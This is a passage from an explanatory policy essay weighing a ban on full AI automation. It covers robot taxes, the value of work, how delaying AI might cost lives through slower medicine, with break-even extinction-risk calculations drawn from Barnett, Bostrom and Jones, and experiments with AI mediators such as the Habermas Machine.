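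The outcome also depends on what business owners do with their profits. In the basic model, they spend nothing on the firms' products. If they spent half their profits on those products, each firm in the example would still automate 61 jobs, but as the share approached 100%, the excess automation would disappear. A critic of a similar forecast, quoted by Finviz, thinks that income from AI must go to someone who is likely to spend it. Korinek and Juelfs go further and argue that an economy could thrive even if all its output went into investment, with machines producing inputs for other machines. That would keep firms in business but do little for people who had lost their wages.

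*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) reaches similar conclusions with a model of a local economy. Spending by owners changes the size of the effect, and it can disappear if displaced workers quickly find other jobs nearby. Jobs in another region don't help, because the workers spend their wages there.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be evidence for their theory, especially in industries with many small competitors. They concede that automation has not yet displaced workers on the scale needed to test it.

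### A tax or a ban?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the example, the tax is $30 per job, and it makes each firm stop automating at 35 jobs. None of the five other policies they consider (retraining, a basic income, a tax on profits, employee share ownership, and private bargaining) fully corrects the problem. A basic income, for instance, gives people more to spend but doesn't change what a firm gains by replacing the next worker.

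They do not compare the tax with a ban, but their equations allow the comparison. These are the daily results for each firm, compared with no automation:

| Policy | Jobs automated, out of 100 | Change in profit | Income of the original workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65 | +$162.50 | $5,450 |
| Ban on automating the last job | 65 | +$162.50 | $5,450 |
| $30 tax, with the revenue returned to firms | 35 | +$612.50 | $7,550 |
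| Ban on replacing anyone | 0 | $0 | $10,000 |

A ban on full automation has no effect here, because firms stop at 65 jobs anyway. It would matter only if AI became so cheap or easy to use that firms wanted to automate everything, and even then a firm could comply by keeping one employee.

A ban on replacing anyone protects workers' income best but leaves firms worse off than no policy would. With these numbers, a government would choose the ban over the tax if it valued a dollar of workers' income at least half as much as a dollar of profit. Even a government that cared only about profit would choose the ban if AI cost $65 or more per job, because automation would then save firms no more than it lost them in sales.

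This apparently strong economic case for a very strict ban comes from a model that leaves out most of what a ban would cost. In the basic version, AI and a person produce the same amount, so the economy loses no output when the law forbids AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more than a person. The best level of automation stays the same in that case because they measure incomes in money, and the extra output only lowers prices. They acknowledge that this understates what people gain from being able to buy more. The reserved-task calculation has roughly the opposite weakness, since it counts goods and ignores lost spending. Neither model is enough on its own to determine whether a ban is worth its cost.

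A cap of 35 automated jobs per firm would give the same result as the tax if all firms were identical. If they differed, the tax would let those with the most to gain automate more while the others kept their workers, but a uniform cap would hold every firm to the same limit. The tax also raises money, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending on retraining. That would help displaced workers recover more of their pay and so reduce the tax needed later. Under either the tax or a ban on replacing workers, a government would have to measure how much each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad.

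The right tax would change over time, and economists disagree about the direction. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a study by Guerreiro and colleagues found that the best robot tax falls to zero as displaced workers retire and younger people choose their occupations with automation in mind. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes a nearly opposite result by Thümmel, with subsidies while automation is new and a tax once machines are cheap and inequality has grown. A legislature can adjust a tax rate every year as evidence comes in, but a ban is harder to adjust. Supporters of a ban who fear that governments will give way to pressure may see this as an advantage.

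Instead of banning full automation, governments could tax the profits from AI, which would not block its productive uses. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge on large firms' AI profits above the level they earned before adopting AI, with the money going to the workers most exposed. However, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that such a levy reduces the supply of AI and finds that it lowers efficiency, though it gives no precise figure.

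None of these taxes would guarantee that people remained necessary. If AI in the seven-firm example cost nothing and were half as hard to fit into each job, the firms would automate all 100 jobs even with the $30 tax, and doing so would also maximise their joint profit. A tax can correct for lost spending, but someone who wants a ban to preserve human leverage would need a tax that kept rising as AI improved, until it worked like a ban.

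### Work for its own sake

Work can bring structure, friends, status and a sense of purpose, so some people would want to preserve it even if machines could supply everything and everyone had an income. Korinek and Juelfs take this view seriously, although they favour phasing work out. They measure a job's total value to a worker by the payment that would leave her equally happy without it. If that payment is less than her wage, a machine that did the job cheaply enough could leave everyone better off, with some of the savings going to her. If it is more than her wage, or if no payment would be enough, she should keep working even when her work produces nothing of value to anyone else.

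Korinek and Juelfs suspect that most people are in the group who could accept less than their wage. They cite a Gallup finding that nearly 85% of employees worldwide, and 65% in the United States, are not engaged or are actively disengaged in their work. But people can dislike their job and still want to have one. Korinek and Juelfs also cite a review which found that people who lose their jobs suffer in mental and physical health, withdraw socially and have more family trouble, and that their children do worse at school.

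Retirement, by contrast, makes people happier on average. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that the harm of not working depends heavily on how society views it, and they hope people can come to see the end of work as a retirement that humanity has earned. But retired people have worked for decades, and a 20-year-old who had never had a job, and never expected one, might find it harder to feel that she had earned her leisure.

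People who enjoy their work can continue it without a ban if they have another income. If work benefits others, for example through political stability, or if people underestimate how much they benefit from it themselves, Korinek and Juelfs find that the best policy is to subsidize work by the amount of benefit that workers overlook. In their formula, the subsidy is larger when an extra dollar of spending matters less to people, so a society made rich by machines should be willing to pay more for these benefits than a poor one.

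Korinek and Juelfs also discuss a hiring mandate, under which a company would have to employ a certain number of people for every million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. Companies would compete to offer pleasant jobs, because people would accept lower pay for work they enjoyed. Machines could still do everything else, so the mandate would reduce output far less than reserving a bottleneck task for people. The main loss would be the time of people who might rather be doing something else.

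Neither a subsidy nor a mandate would make the work useful, and for some people being useful is the whole point of having a job. Restrepo observes that work has made people feel they would be missed if they stopped. If half of all workers stopped today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but after general AI it would hardly be affected. A ban could restore this feeling only in part. If the law required a radiologist's signature, her colleagues would miss her when she stayed at home, but mostly because they needed the signature rather than her skill.

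## What would medicine and ageing research lose?

About 60 million people die every year, mostly from disease and the effects of ageing. If AI could find cures sooner by replacing human researchers, some people who might have lived would die under a law that held it back. Most writers who raise this objection are arguing against a pause in developing general AI or superintelligence. A ban on full automation might delay medicine much less, because it would leave AI-assisted research legal.

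### Deaths during a delay

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, says that slowing AI down would greatly harm people alive today, largely by delaying medical progress. He would still accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut the risk by one point. He writes that a decade's delay would mean the deaths of nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved. That figure is too high, since about 600 million people die from all causes in a decade at the current rate.

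It is easy to work out roughly where the balance lies. Let D be the number of deaths a year, f the share that the delayed cures would prevent, t the length of the delay in years and N the number of people alive. The delay costs D × f × t lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by Δ saves Δ × N lives on average. The two are equal when

Δ = D × f × t / N

If a law delays cures by five years, and those cures would prevent half of all deaths, 150 million people will die who could have been saved (60 million deaths a year × 0.5 × 5 years). With 8.2 billion people alive, the law would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 1.8 percentage points to save as many lives on average.

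Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, while a delay would mostly hurt people who died before the cures arrived. Giving weight to future people therefore lowers the reduction in risk that a delay has to achieve. The last four columns give the break-even reduction, in percentage points, for different weights on all future people together:

| Delay | Lives lost | No weight | Same weight as everyone alive | 9 times the weight | 99 times the weight |
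|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 million | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 5 years | 150 million | 1.8 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 10 years | 300 million | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 20 years | 600 million | 7.3 | 3.7 | 0.73 | 0.07 |

Barnett's two judgements are both consistent with the column that gives future people no weight. But if future people together counted three times as much as everyone alive, even his example of a ten-year delay to reduce the risk by one percentage point would be worth it.

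The break-even reduction also depends heavily on what we assume about the cures. For a five-year delay, it falls from 1.8 points to 0.37 if the cures would prevent only a tenth of deaths. Counting years of life instead of lives lowers it from 1.8 points to 0.46, if a cure would give a 75-year-old another ten years and extinction would take about 40 from the average person. This adjustment would disappear if the cures reversed ageing, because a 75-year-old who died waiting for them would then lose about as many years as anyone else.

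### Barnett on future generations

Barnett knows that future generations could outweigh his side of the calculation. Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the very distant future, often cite *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It estimated that humanity could eventually support more than 10²³ lives if it spread through space. On that estimate, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than saving billions of people now.

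Barnett replies that an asteroid might leave the Earth lifeless, but AI systems that killed humanity would probably survive and could build their own civilisation. He would still regard human extinction by AI as a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but he doesn't think it would destroy the long-term future. This reply works only if an AI civilisation could be about as valuable as a human one, which people can reject if they want humans in particular to have a future or doubt that AI can be conscious.

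He also thinks that delay would do very little to improve safety. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He believes AI is improving in the same way, and he considers the risk of extinction very low in any case. But in all his examples, people survived the accidents and could learn from them. An AI accident that killed everybody, or put AI permanently in control, would not allow a second attempt. If he is right that delay doesn't reduce the risk, though, concern for future generations can't justify it, however much weight they are given.

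### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom has since examined the question from the point of view of people already alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

His simplest version offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful launch would bring medicine that kept everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

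(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that threshold depends almost entirely on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The more realistic versions let people wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death now (1/40), m₁ the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the proportion by which safety work reduces the danger each year. Bostrom's assumptions then imply that people should wait until the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

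P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k), where k = −ln(1 − r)

The top line is the yearly risk of death that a launch would remove, so a higher death rate today makes people less willing to wait. If safety work reduces the danger by 10% a year, P* is about 19%. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in the danger | 5% danger at the start | 20% at the start | 50% at the start | 80% at the start |
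|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if progress is fast, but if it is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement in safety.

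In Bostrom's model, if the danger starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch is eight months. The wait rises to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch at once. If each extra year of life is worth less to someone who already expects many, the best wait is 1.1 years.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours moving quickly to general AI and pausing just before wide deployment. In many of his scenarios, this pause lasts between a few months and a few years. A ban on full automation might fit this advice if it restricted deployment and left development alone. But Bostrom proposes only a temporary pause, and he worries that it could become permanent.

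### A cure for ageing without superintelligence

People might accept a longer delay if medicine improved without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, they become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because five years at today's risk and 45 years at a tenth of it are equivalent to 9.5 years of waiting now.

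He also models a sudden fall in the death rate, to one in 1,400 a year, when general AI becomes available. If this happens in five years and the initial danger is 50%, the best pause before deployment rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. With an initial danger of 80%, it rises from 2.2 years to 7.4, or to 22 years for people who discount the future at only 1.5% a year.

Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough could come from specialised AI or from research that doesn't use AI, and that it is more plausible if general AI is several decades away. But he does not estimate its probability, and he assumes in his main results that it won't happen. If the breakthrough has a good chance of happening, those results exaggerate the case for an early launch.

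### Whose lives count

Older and sicker people have more reason to want an early launch. If safety work reduces the danger by 10% a year, Bostrom's equations imply that someone with ten years left to live should accept a 48% chance of catastrophe, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the chance falls to 13%. Bostrom expects poor and unhappy people to prefer an earlier launch too, since they have less to lose. If policy gives extra weight to the worst-off, the best launch date becomes earlier.

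Not everyone decides this question by self-interest alone. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent. People may want their children to live long lives, though Bostrom points out that they may also want to save their parents.

Critics discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online objected that it leaves out future generations. One argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another objected that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, but the paper's model could justify launching superintelligence when many people did not want it. Bostrom answered that he was studying one part of a more complicated moral view and did not endorse it as the whole truth. He also says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

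### Jones on growth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept in exchange for AI's possible benefits. In his main example, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. He then supposes that AI also halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

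| γ | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption would not justify much risk. At a γ of 2, it would raise the highest acceptable risk from 4.9% to only 7.1%, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more goods. Longer life doesn't lose value in the same way. Jones says that deaths from disease and extinction are "in the same units".

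The jump comes from the lower death rate. If consumption stayed constant, the value of the future in his model would be proportional to 1/(ρ − b + m), where ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. He sets ρ − b at 1%. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the denominator from 2% to 1.5%, so society should accept a risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2 = 25% for the longer lives alone.

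Jones's results seem to conflict with the break-even table when future generations get more weight. If AI brings extreme wealth but no longer lives, more weight on the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of his examples. This is because his model only compares using AI with never using it, so refusal deprives every later generation of longer lives. With a temporary delay, later generations still get the cures. A ban meant to be permanent could therefore impose the loss Jones describes if there were no other way to achieve the same medical progress.

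*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers, from humanity's point of view, when to launch superintelligence, weighing the danger of launching it against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

Jones acknowledges that his 2023 model leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. He examines it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending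 that does little to reduce it. If this spending could make AI as safe as a delay would, it would do so without holding back any cures.

### Is delaying a cure a harm?

Some opponents of AI regulation say that a government that blocks a cure harms the patients who die without it, just as someone would who stopped an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. Critics of this argument reply that the disease kills the patients and the government only fails to save them. They say that a factory whose pollution causes cancer harms people, but a scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered a cure does not, and neither does an agency that refuses her a grant.

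Most people demand a much stronger reason for harming someone than for failing to help. Supporters of a ban therefore have to show that it is clearly necessary if delaying medical progress counts as harm, but only that it does more good than the alternative if the delay counts as a lost benefit.

A ban is more like stopping a surgeon than refusing a grant, because it uses force against people who are willing to do the work. But people can also do harm by stopping work without being forced to. A surgeon who chooses to walk out halfway through an operation harms the patient, because she had taken on a duty to that patient. AI companies have no such duty to the people who might one day benefit from their research.

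The surgery example also differs from AI because an operation endangers only a patient who has agreed to it, while an AI system that could cause extinction endangers everyone. Medical regulators already keep new treatments from patients until trials show they are reasonably safe, although some people die in the meantime. Someone who calls that delay a harm can still think it justified. Whether or not delay is called a harm, the deaths it causes count fully in the break-even calculation, and the label affects only how strong the evidence for a ban should be.

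### How much of the delay a ban would cause

Most bans on full automation would delay medicine by much less than five years. A ban on firms without staff would hardly affect drug research. If the law reserved for humans only the decision to begin testing a drug on people, a scientist could spend a week on each decision without adding much to the years that testing takes. A law that reserved all scientific work for humans would cause a much longer delay, and a prohibition on superintelligence would rule out any medicine that only superintelligence could provide.

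Suppose, for illustration, that a new drug takes twelve years to reach patients, with four for research and eight for trials, approval and manufacturing. If fully automated research were ten times as fast, the drug would arrive after 8.4 years. If the law required people to direct the research, and AI made them five times as fast, it would arrive after 8.8 years, about five months later. If the delayed cures would prevent half of all deaths, that delay would lead to 12 million deaths, and the ban would have to reduce extinction risk by 0.15 percentage points to save as many people. If the law forbade researchers to use AI at all, the delay would be 3.6 years and the required reduction 1.3 points.

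A ban could limit how many drugs researchers work on, which the timetable for one drug does not show. If 10,000 teams could each supervise five projects, the law would limit them to 50,000 projects, while unsupervised AI might run a million. But if hospitals could test only 20,000 drugs, the limit would hardly matter, except that more projects would give hospitals better drugs to choose from. A ban would therefore lead to far more deaths if medicine is short of researchers than if it is short of trial volunteers, clinics and factories.

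Covid-19 vaccines suggest that invention can be a small part of the work of developing a medicine. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. The company had to recruit tens of thousands of volunteers and wait to see who fell ill. AI might help to find volunteers, write applications and review results, but a trial that needs a year of observation would still take a year. AI could perhaps predict a drug's effects well enough for regulators to accept smaller trials, but they would first want to compare many such predictions with what happened in real patients.

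Bostrom also doubts that AI just short of general AI would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments need extensive trials and then time to reach patients worldwide. Barnett puts more emphasis on medicine's dependence on other industries. In a comment on his own post, he says that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because hospitals could not have used them until other industries could liquefy helium on a large scale. He concludes that medical AI alone would not cure cancer or reverse ageing, and that medicine needs AI agents that can do many kinds of jobs.

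If Barnett is right, exempting laboratories from a ban would not fully protect medicine, because slowing chemical plants or machine building would slow medicine too. But his example also suggests that general AI would take a long time to deliver cures, since someone would have to build those industries first. Under most versions of a ban, workers with AI tools could build them in the meantime.

Even if each drug needs eight years of testing, a law that delays its discovery by five years still delays the cure by five years. A bottleneck makes a ban less harmful only where the bottleneck would have held up the cure anyway, as when a drug discovered sooner would only have waited longer for a place in a hospital's trial programme.

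A ban could also slow medicine indirectly, by making researchers wait longer for better AI tools. Bostrom notes that employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers would probably slow AI progress somewhat, even if legislators passed them for other reasons. He does not estimate the size of this effect, and it could delay medicine more than the ban's direct effect on laboratory work.

### Why ageing is slow to study

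Ageing drugs are particularly difficult to test because their effects may take years to appear. Suppose researchers give a drug to half of 10,000 volunteers aged about 70. Without it, 2% would die in the first year, and their risk of death would double about every eight years, as it roughly does for adults in general. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference in deaths at the usual 5% significance level.

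- If the drug halved the risk of death at once, the trial would take about six months.
- If it stopped ageing completely but repaired no existing damage, the trial would take a little over four years. In the first year, treated and untreated people would die at nearly the same rate.
- If it slowed ageing by a fifth, the trial would take about 11 years.

The calculation ignores people who drop out or stop taking the drug, so real trials would need more time or more volunteers. Researchers could finish sooner if they had a blood test that reliably predicted how long people would live. But they would have to follow some people for years to prove that a drug that improved the test result also lengthened life. AI could suggest better tests and drugs, and if it found treatments that repaired damage quickly, trials would be much shorter.

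Most of the wait in such a trial would be the same with or without a ban on full automation, because the ban wouldn't change how fast the volunteers age. Governments could reduce the rest of the delay by paying for more trials at once and letting researchers use AI freely under human direction.

Faster progress in ordinary medicine would also make it easier to wait for safer AI. In Bostrom's model, if the danger of launching AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years at today's death rate. If medicine halved that rate, the best wait would be 15.3 years, by which time the danger would have fallen to 10%.

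## What would global coordination lose?

States often fail to cooperate even when almost all of them would gain from it. They build weapons they would rather nobody had, hide disease outbreaks and leave others to cut emissions. Some people who want faster AI development argue that advanced AI could solve these problems. If so, a ban would delay cures and also leave humanity exposed for longer to war, pandemics and climate change. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence with the right aims could predict the effects of major decisions, help states avoid war and counter new biological weapons.

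A more radical version would let AI take over much of government. Its supporters say that human institutions make too many mistakes for a world with nuclear weapons, and that a superintelligence would have better judgement and no nation of its own to favour. A ban on full automation that covered government would block this plan, because AI would replace politicians and officials. Most bans would still allow AI to advise them.

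### The Habermas Machine

The best-known evidence that AI can help people agree comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that Google DeepMind built to write statements a divided group could endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 adults in the UK.

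Participants, usually in groups of five, spent five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counted these predictions as votes. The members then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used these criticisms to produce revised statements for another vote. The whole round took about 15 minutes.

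The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The experiment included no professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers adjusted for length.

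The groups also became less divided after mediation. Tessler and colleagues scored agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a three-to-two split scored 20 and unanimity scored 100. The average score rose by about eight points. It did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, which suggests that exposure to other views was not enough. But a human mediator may also be able to reduce division, because views converged in a similar way when groups preferred the human's statement.

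The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population in age, ethnicity, class and region. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Disputes between states are probably more like Brexit than prison policy, because the two sides have often argued for years and built their politics around the disagreement.

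This assembly was the team's own replication, and no outside group appears to have repeated the experiment directly. Related studies give mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money between charities. Their average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, though they felt very slightly less heard with one. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) had 711 people discuss politics in groups that they could leave. People sorted themselves less by opinion when AI suggested messages that took other members' views into account, but the sorting hardly changed when its suggestions centred on the user's own view. If this last result carries over to diplomacy, governments that each build an AI to argue their own case may not come any closer together.

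Critics also question what the machine's success means. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's objection that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and thought it was objective. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may work against the free exchange Habermas had in mind. Some people may never take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

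### Disputes with something at stake

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments didn't have to give anything up when they endorsed a statement. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested AI mediators in a dispute where each side wanted something from the other. Each of 164 people played an online seller, and a language model played a customer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argued about a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had posted about each other. Sellers could earn a bonus for getting what they had said they wanted most. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a human one and some had none.

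The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs. They may also have helped the two sides find better deals where good trades were available, but this result was only marginally significant. The human mediators were again amateurs, recruited online and paid a few dollars.

Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Palestinian and Israeli peace activists, including Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank, used similar methods. Their process combined online dialogues, language models and a ranking method that favoured statements with support on both sides. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the resulting joint statements, which included demands to world leaders. That is impressive during a war,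 but people who work for peace already share an aim that the warring leaders may not, and we can't tell from a single case how much they would have agreed on without AI.

### One large risk or many small ones

The strongest case for building superintelligence quickly starts from the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which civilisation will either make itself secure or perish. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) takes the term from earlier writers. Every year brings some chance of a catastrophe from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or something else. If superintelligence could end this danger, building it would be worth some risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises a related model by Aschenbrenner, in which faster growth can improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk at first, because it shortens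 the dangerous period.

The argument has a condition. Building superintelligence improves humanity's chances only if the one-time risk of building it is lower than the risk that would accumulate while people waited. With a yearly background risk h and a wait of T years, the accumulated risk is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If h is 0.2% and T is 50 years, this is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%. On these numbers, someone who thought superintelligence had a 5% chance of destroying humanity should build it, and someone who put the chance at 20% should wait. Other inputs give very different limits:

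| Background risk per year | 10-year wait | 50-year wait | 100-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

Every input is a guess, including the risk from superintelligence. For the background risk, the closest thing to evidence is a survey of expert opinion. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median answer was 5%, or roughly 0.25% a year. But a war that killed ten million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive. If one such war in ten led to extinction or permanent collapse, the existential risk would be about 0.025% a year, or only 1.2% over 50 years.

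Some supporters of developing AI quickly reply that the survivors of a large nuclear war would live in poor, militarised states, which would later build AI for fighting. This is a reason to count some wars that humanity would survive, though it is hard to say how many.

The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would remove all of the background risk. If it removed only half, the highest acceptable one-time risk for a 50-year wait would fall from 9.5% to 4.9%. Superintelligence might also add new yearly risks, for instance by making biological weapons easier to design. Nuclear weapons remained dangerous after states had survived the risks of developing them, and AI might likewise remain dangerous for as long as people have it.

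The biggest weakness is that the sum treats waiting as wasted time, although researchers could use it to make AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date can take account of this if we replace each person's yearly risk of death with humanity's yearly risk of catastrophe. If superintelligence would end the background risk completely, and k again measures the speed of safety progress, humanity should wait until the danger of launching has fallen to

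P* = h / (h + k)

With a background risk of 0.2% a year and a danger that falls by 10% a year, P* is about 1.9%. A danger that starts at 20% takes about 22 years to fall that far, and waiting that long raises the chance of surviving both risks from 80% to 94%. For the same danger and rate of progress, the best wait in Bostrom's main model is only eight months, because that model counts the deaths of individuals, who face a much higher yearly risk than humanity does. The background risk is therefore a much weaker reason to hurry than illness and ageing are, unless safety research is making almost no progress.

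### When interests conflict

Many failures of cooperation would continue even if every government were perfectly well informed, just as firms may automate too much even when they fully understand the problem. Suppose ten equal countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of $3 billion. Each cut is worth $1 billion to every country, including the one that makes it. If all ten act, each pays $3 billion and gains $10 billion. But a country that acts alone pays $3 billion and gains only $1 billion, so each prefers to leave the cuts to the others.

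Governments also have reasons to hide what they know. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 quickly in November 2021, and other countries responded by banning flights from the region. An AI that detected outbreaks earlier would not give governments any more reason to announce them.

The jersey experiment offers a way to measure the scope for a trade that benefits both sides, which a mediator could help them find. Hale and Gratch asked sellers to divide 100 points among the issues according to how much they cared about each, and gave the customer a fixed set of points, with 57 on getting a refund. They then calculated the scope for trade as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets, which is 0 when both sides have the same priorities and 1 when they care about entirely different things. A seller who cared only about removing the bad review would score 0.77, because the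 two could swap a refund for a retraction. A seller with the average preferences in the study would score 0.08, because the refund mattered most to that seller too. When two states want the same piece of land above all else, even a skilled mediator may find little for them to exchange.

Still, intelligence can sometimes change countries' interests. If better technology reduced the cost of cutting emissions from $3 billion to $500 million, each of the ten countries would cut them for its own benefit. AI could also help when rivals would accept a deal but don't trust each other to keep it, for example by searching satellite images for forbidden missile sites. But inspectors need access as well as good analysis. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, then the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and the obstacle to inspections was political.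 A worldwide ban on full automation would also need rivals to agree, so it would face the same difficulties.

Governments might also distrust an AI mediator built in another country. In both mediation experiments, people told the system what they really thought or wanted, which is information that governments guard closely. Even if a superintelligence belonged to no nation, the people who trained it would, so China would have good reason not to give that information to a mediator built by an American company.

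### Diplomats who use AI

Most bans on full automation would still let diplomats use AI to draft treaties, look for trades and predict how a rival would react. Global coordination would suffer only where the people kept in the process slowed down or blocked agreements.

Global coordination could lose very little from a ban on full automation. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people wrote the opinions, criticised the drafts and voted, and AI replaced only the mediator. If the law required a person to approve each group statement before the group saw it, reading the statement's 126 words would take about half a minute. Coordination would lose more if the law reserved mediation for people, especially in large groups. A thousand opinions of average length come to 65,000 words, which would take a human mediator more than four hours to read. Tessler and colleagues expect that their method could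 work with hundreds of people, though they tested it on groups of five at most.

Faster consultation could be valuable. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and other members of the public helped design a new system that medical practitioners and patient groups praised, but the process took 20 years. AI could perhaps have shortened the work of collecting and reconciling their views without replacing anyone in the discussion.

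AI mediators can combine the views of thousands of people, but *Habermolt* (2026) observes that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The next step would be for AI representatives to negotiate on people's behalf. They could test far more possible agreements than human delegates could, but a ban might forbid governments to let them settle anything alone. This is probably the largest loss in diplomacy that a ban would cause. It might be smaller than it looks, because the people who must live with an agreement also have to be persuaded to accept it. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the participants who moved most towards the rest of their group endorsed the final statement most strongly, and nobody would have changed their mind if machines had done all the reading and writing.

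Delay would do the most harm in an emergency, such as the first days of an epidemic. Even then, on-call officials could approve an automated recommendation within hours. In a nuclear crisis, the delay itself may be useful. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A law that kept a person in his position would preserve the chance of such a judgement, although an officer with a few minutes to decide might well believe a system that had never been wrong before.

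## Could such a ban be passed and enforced?

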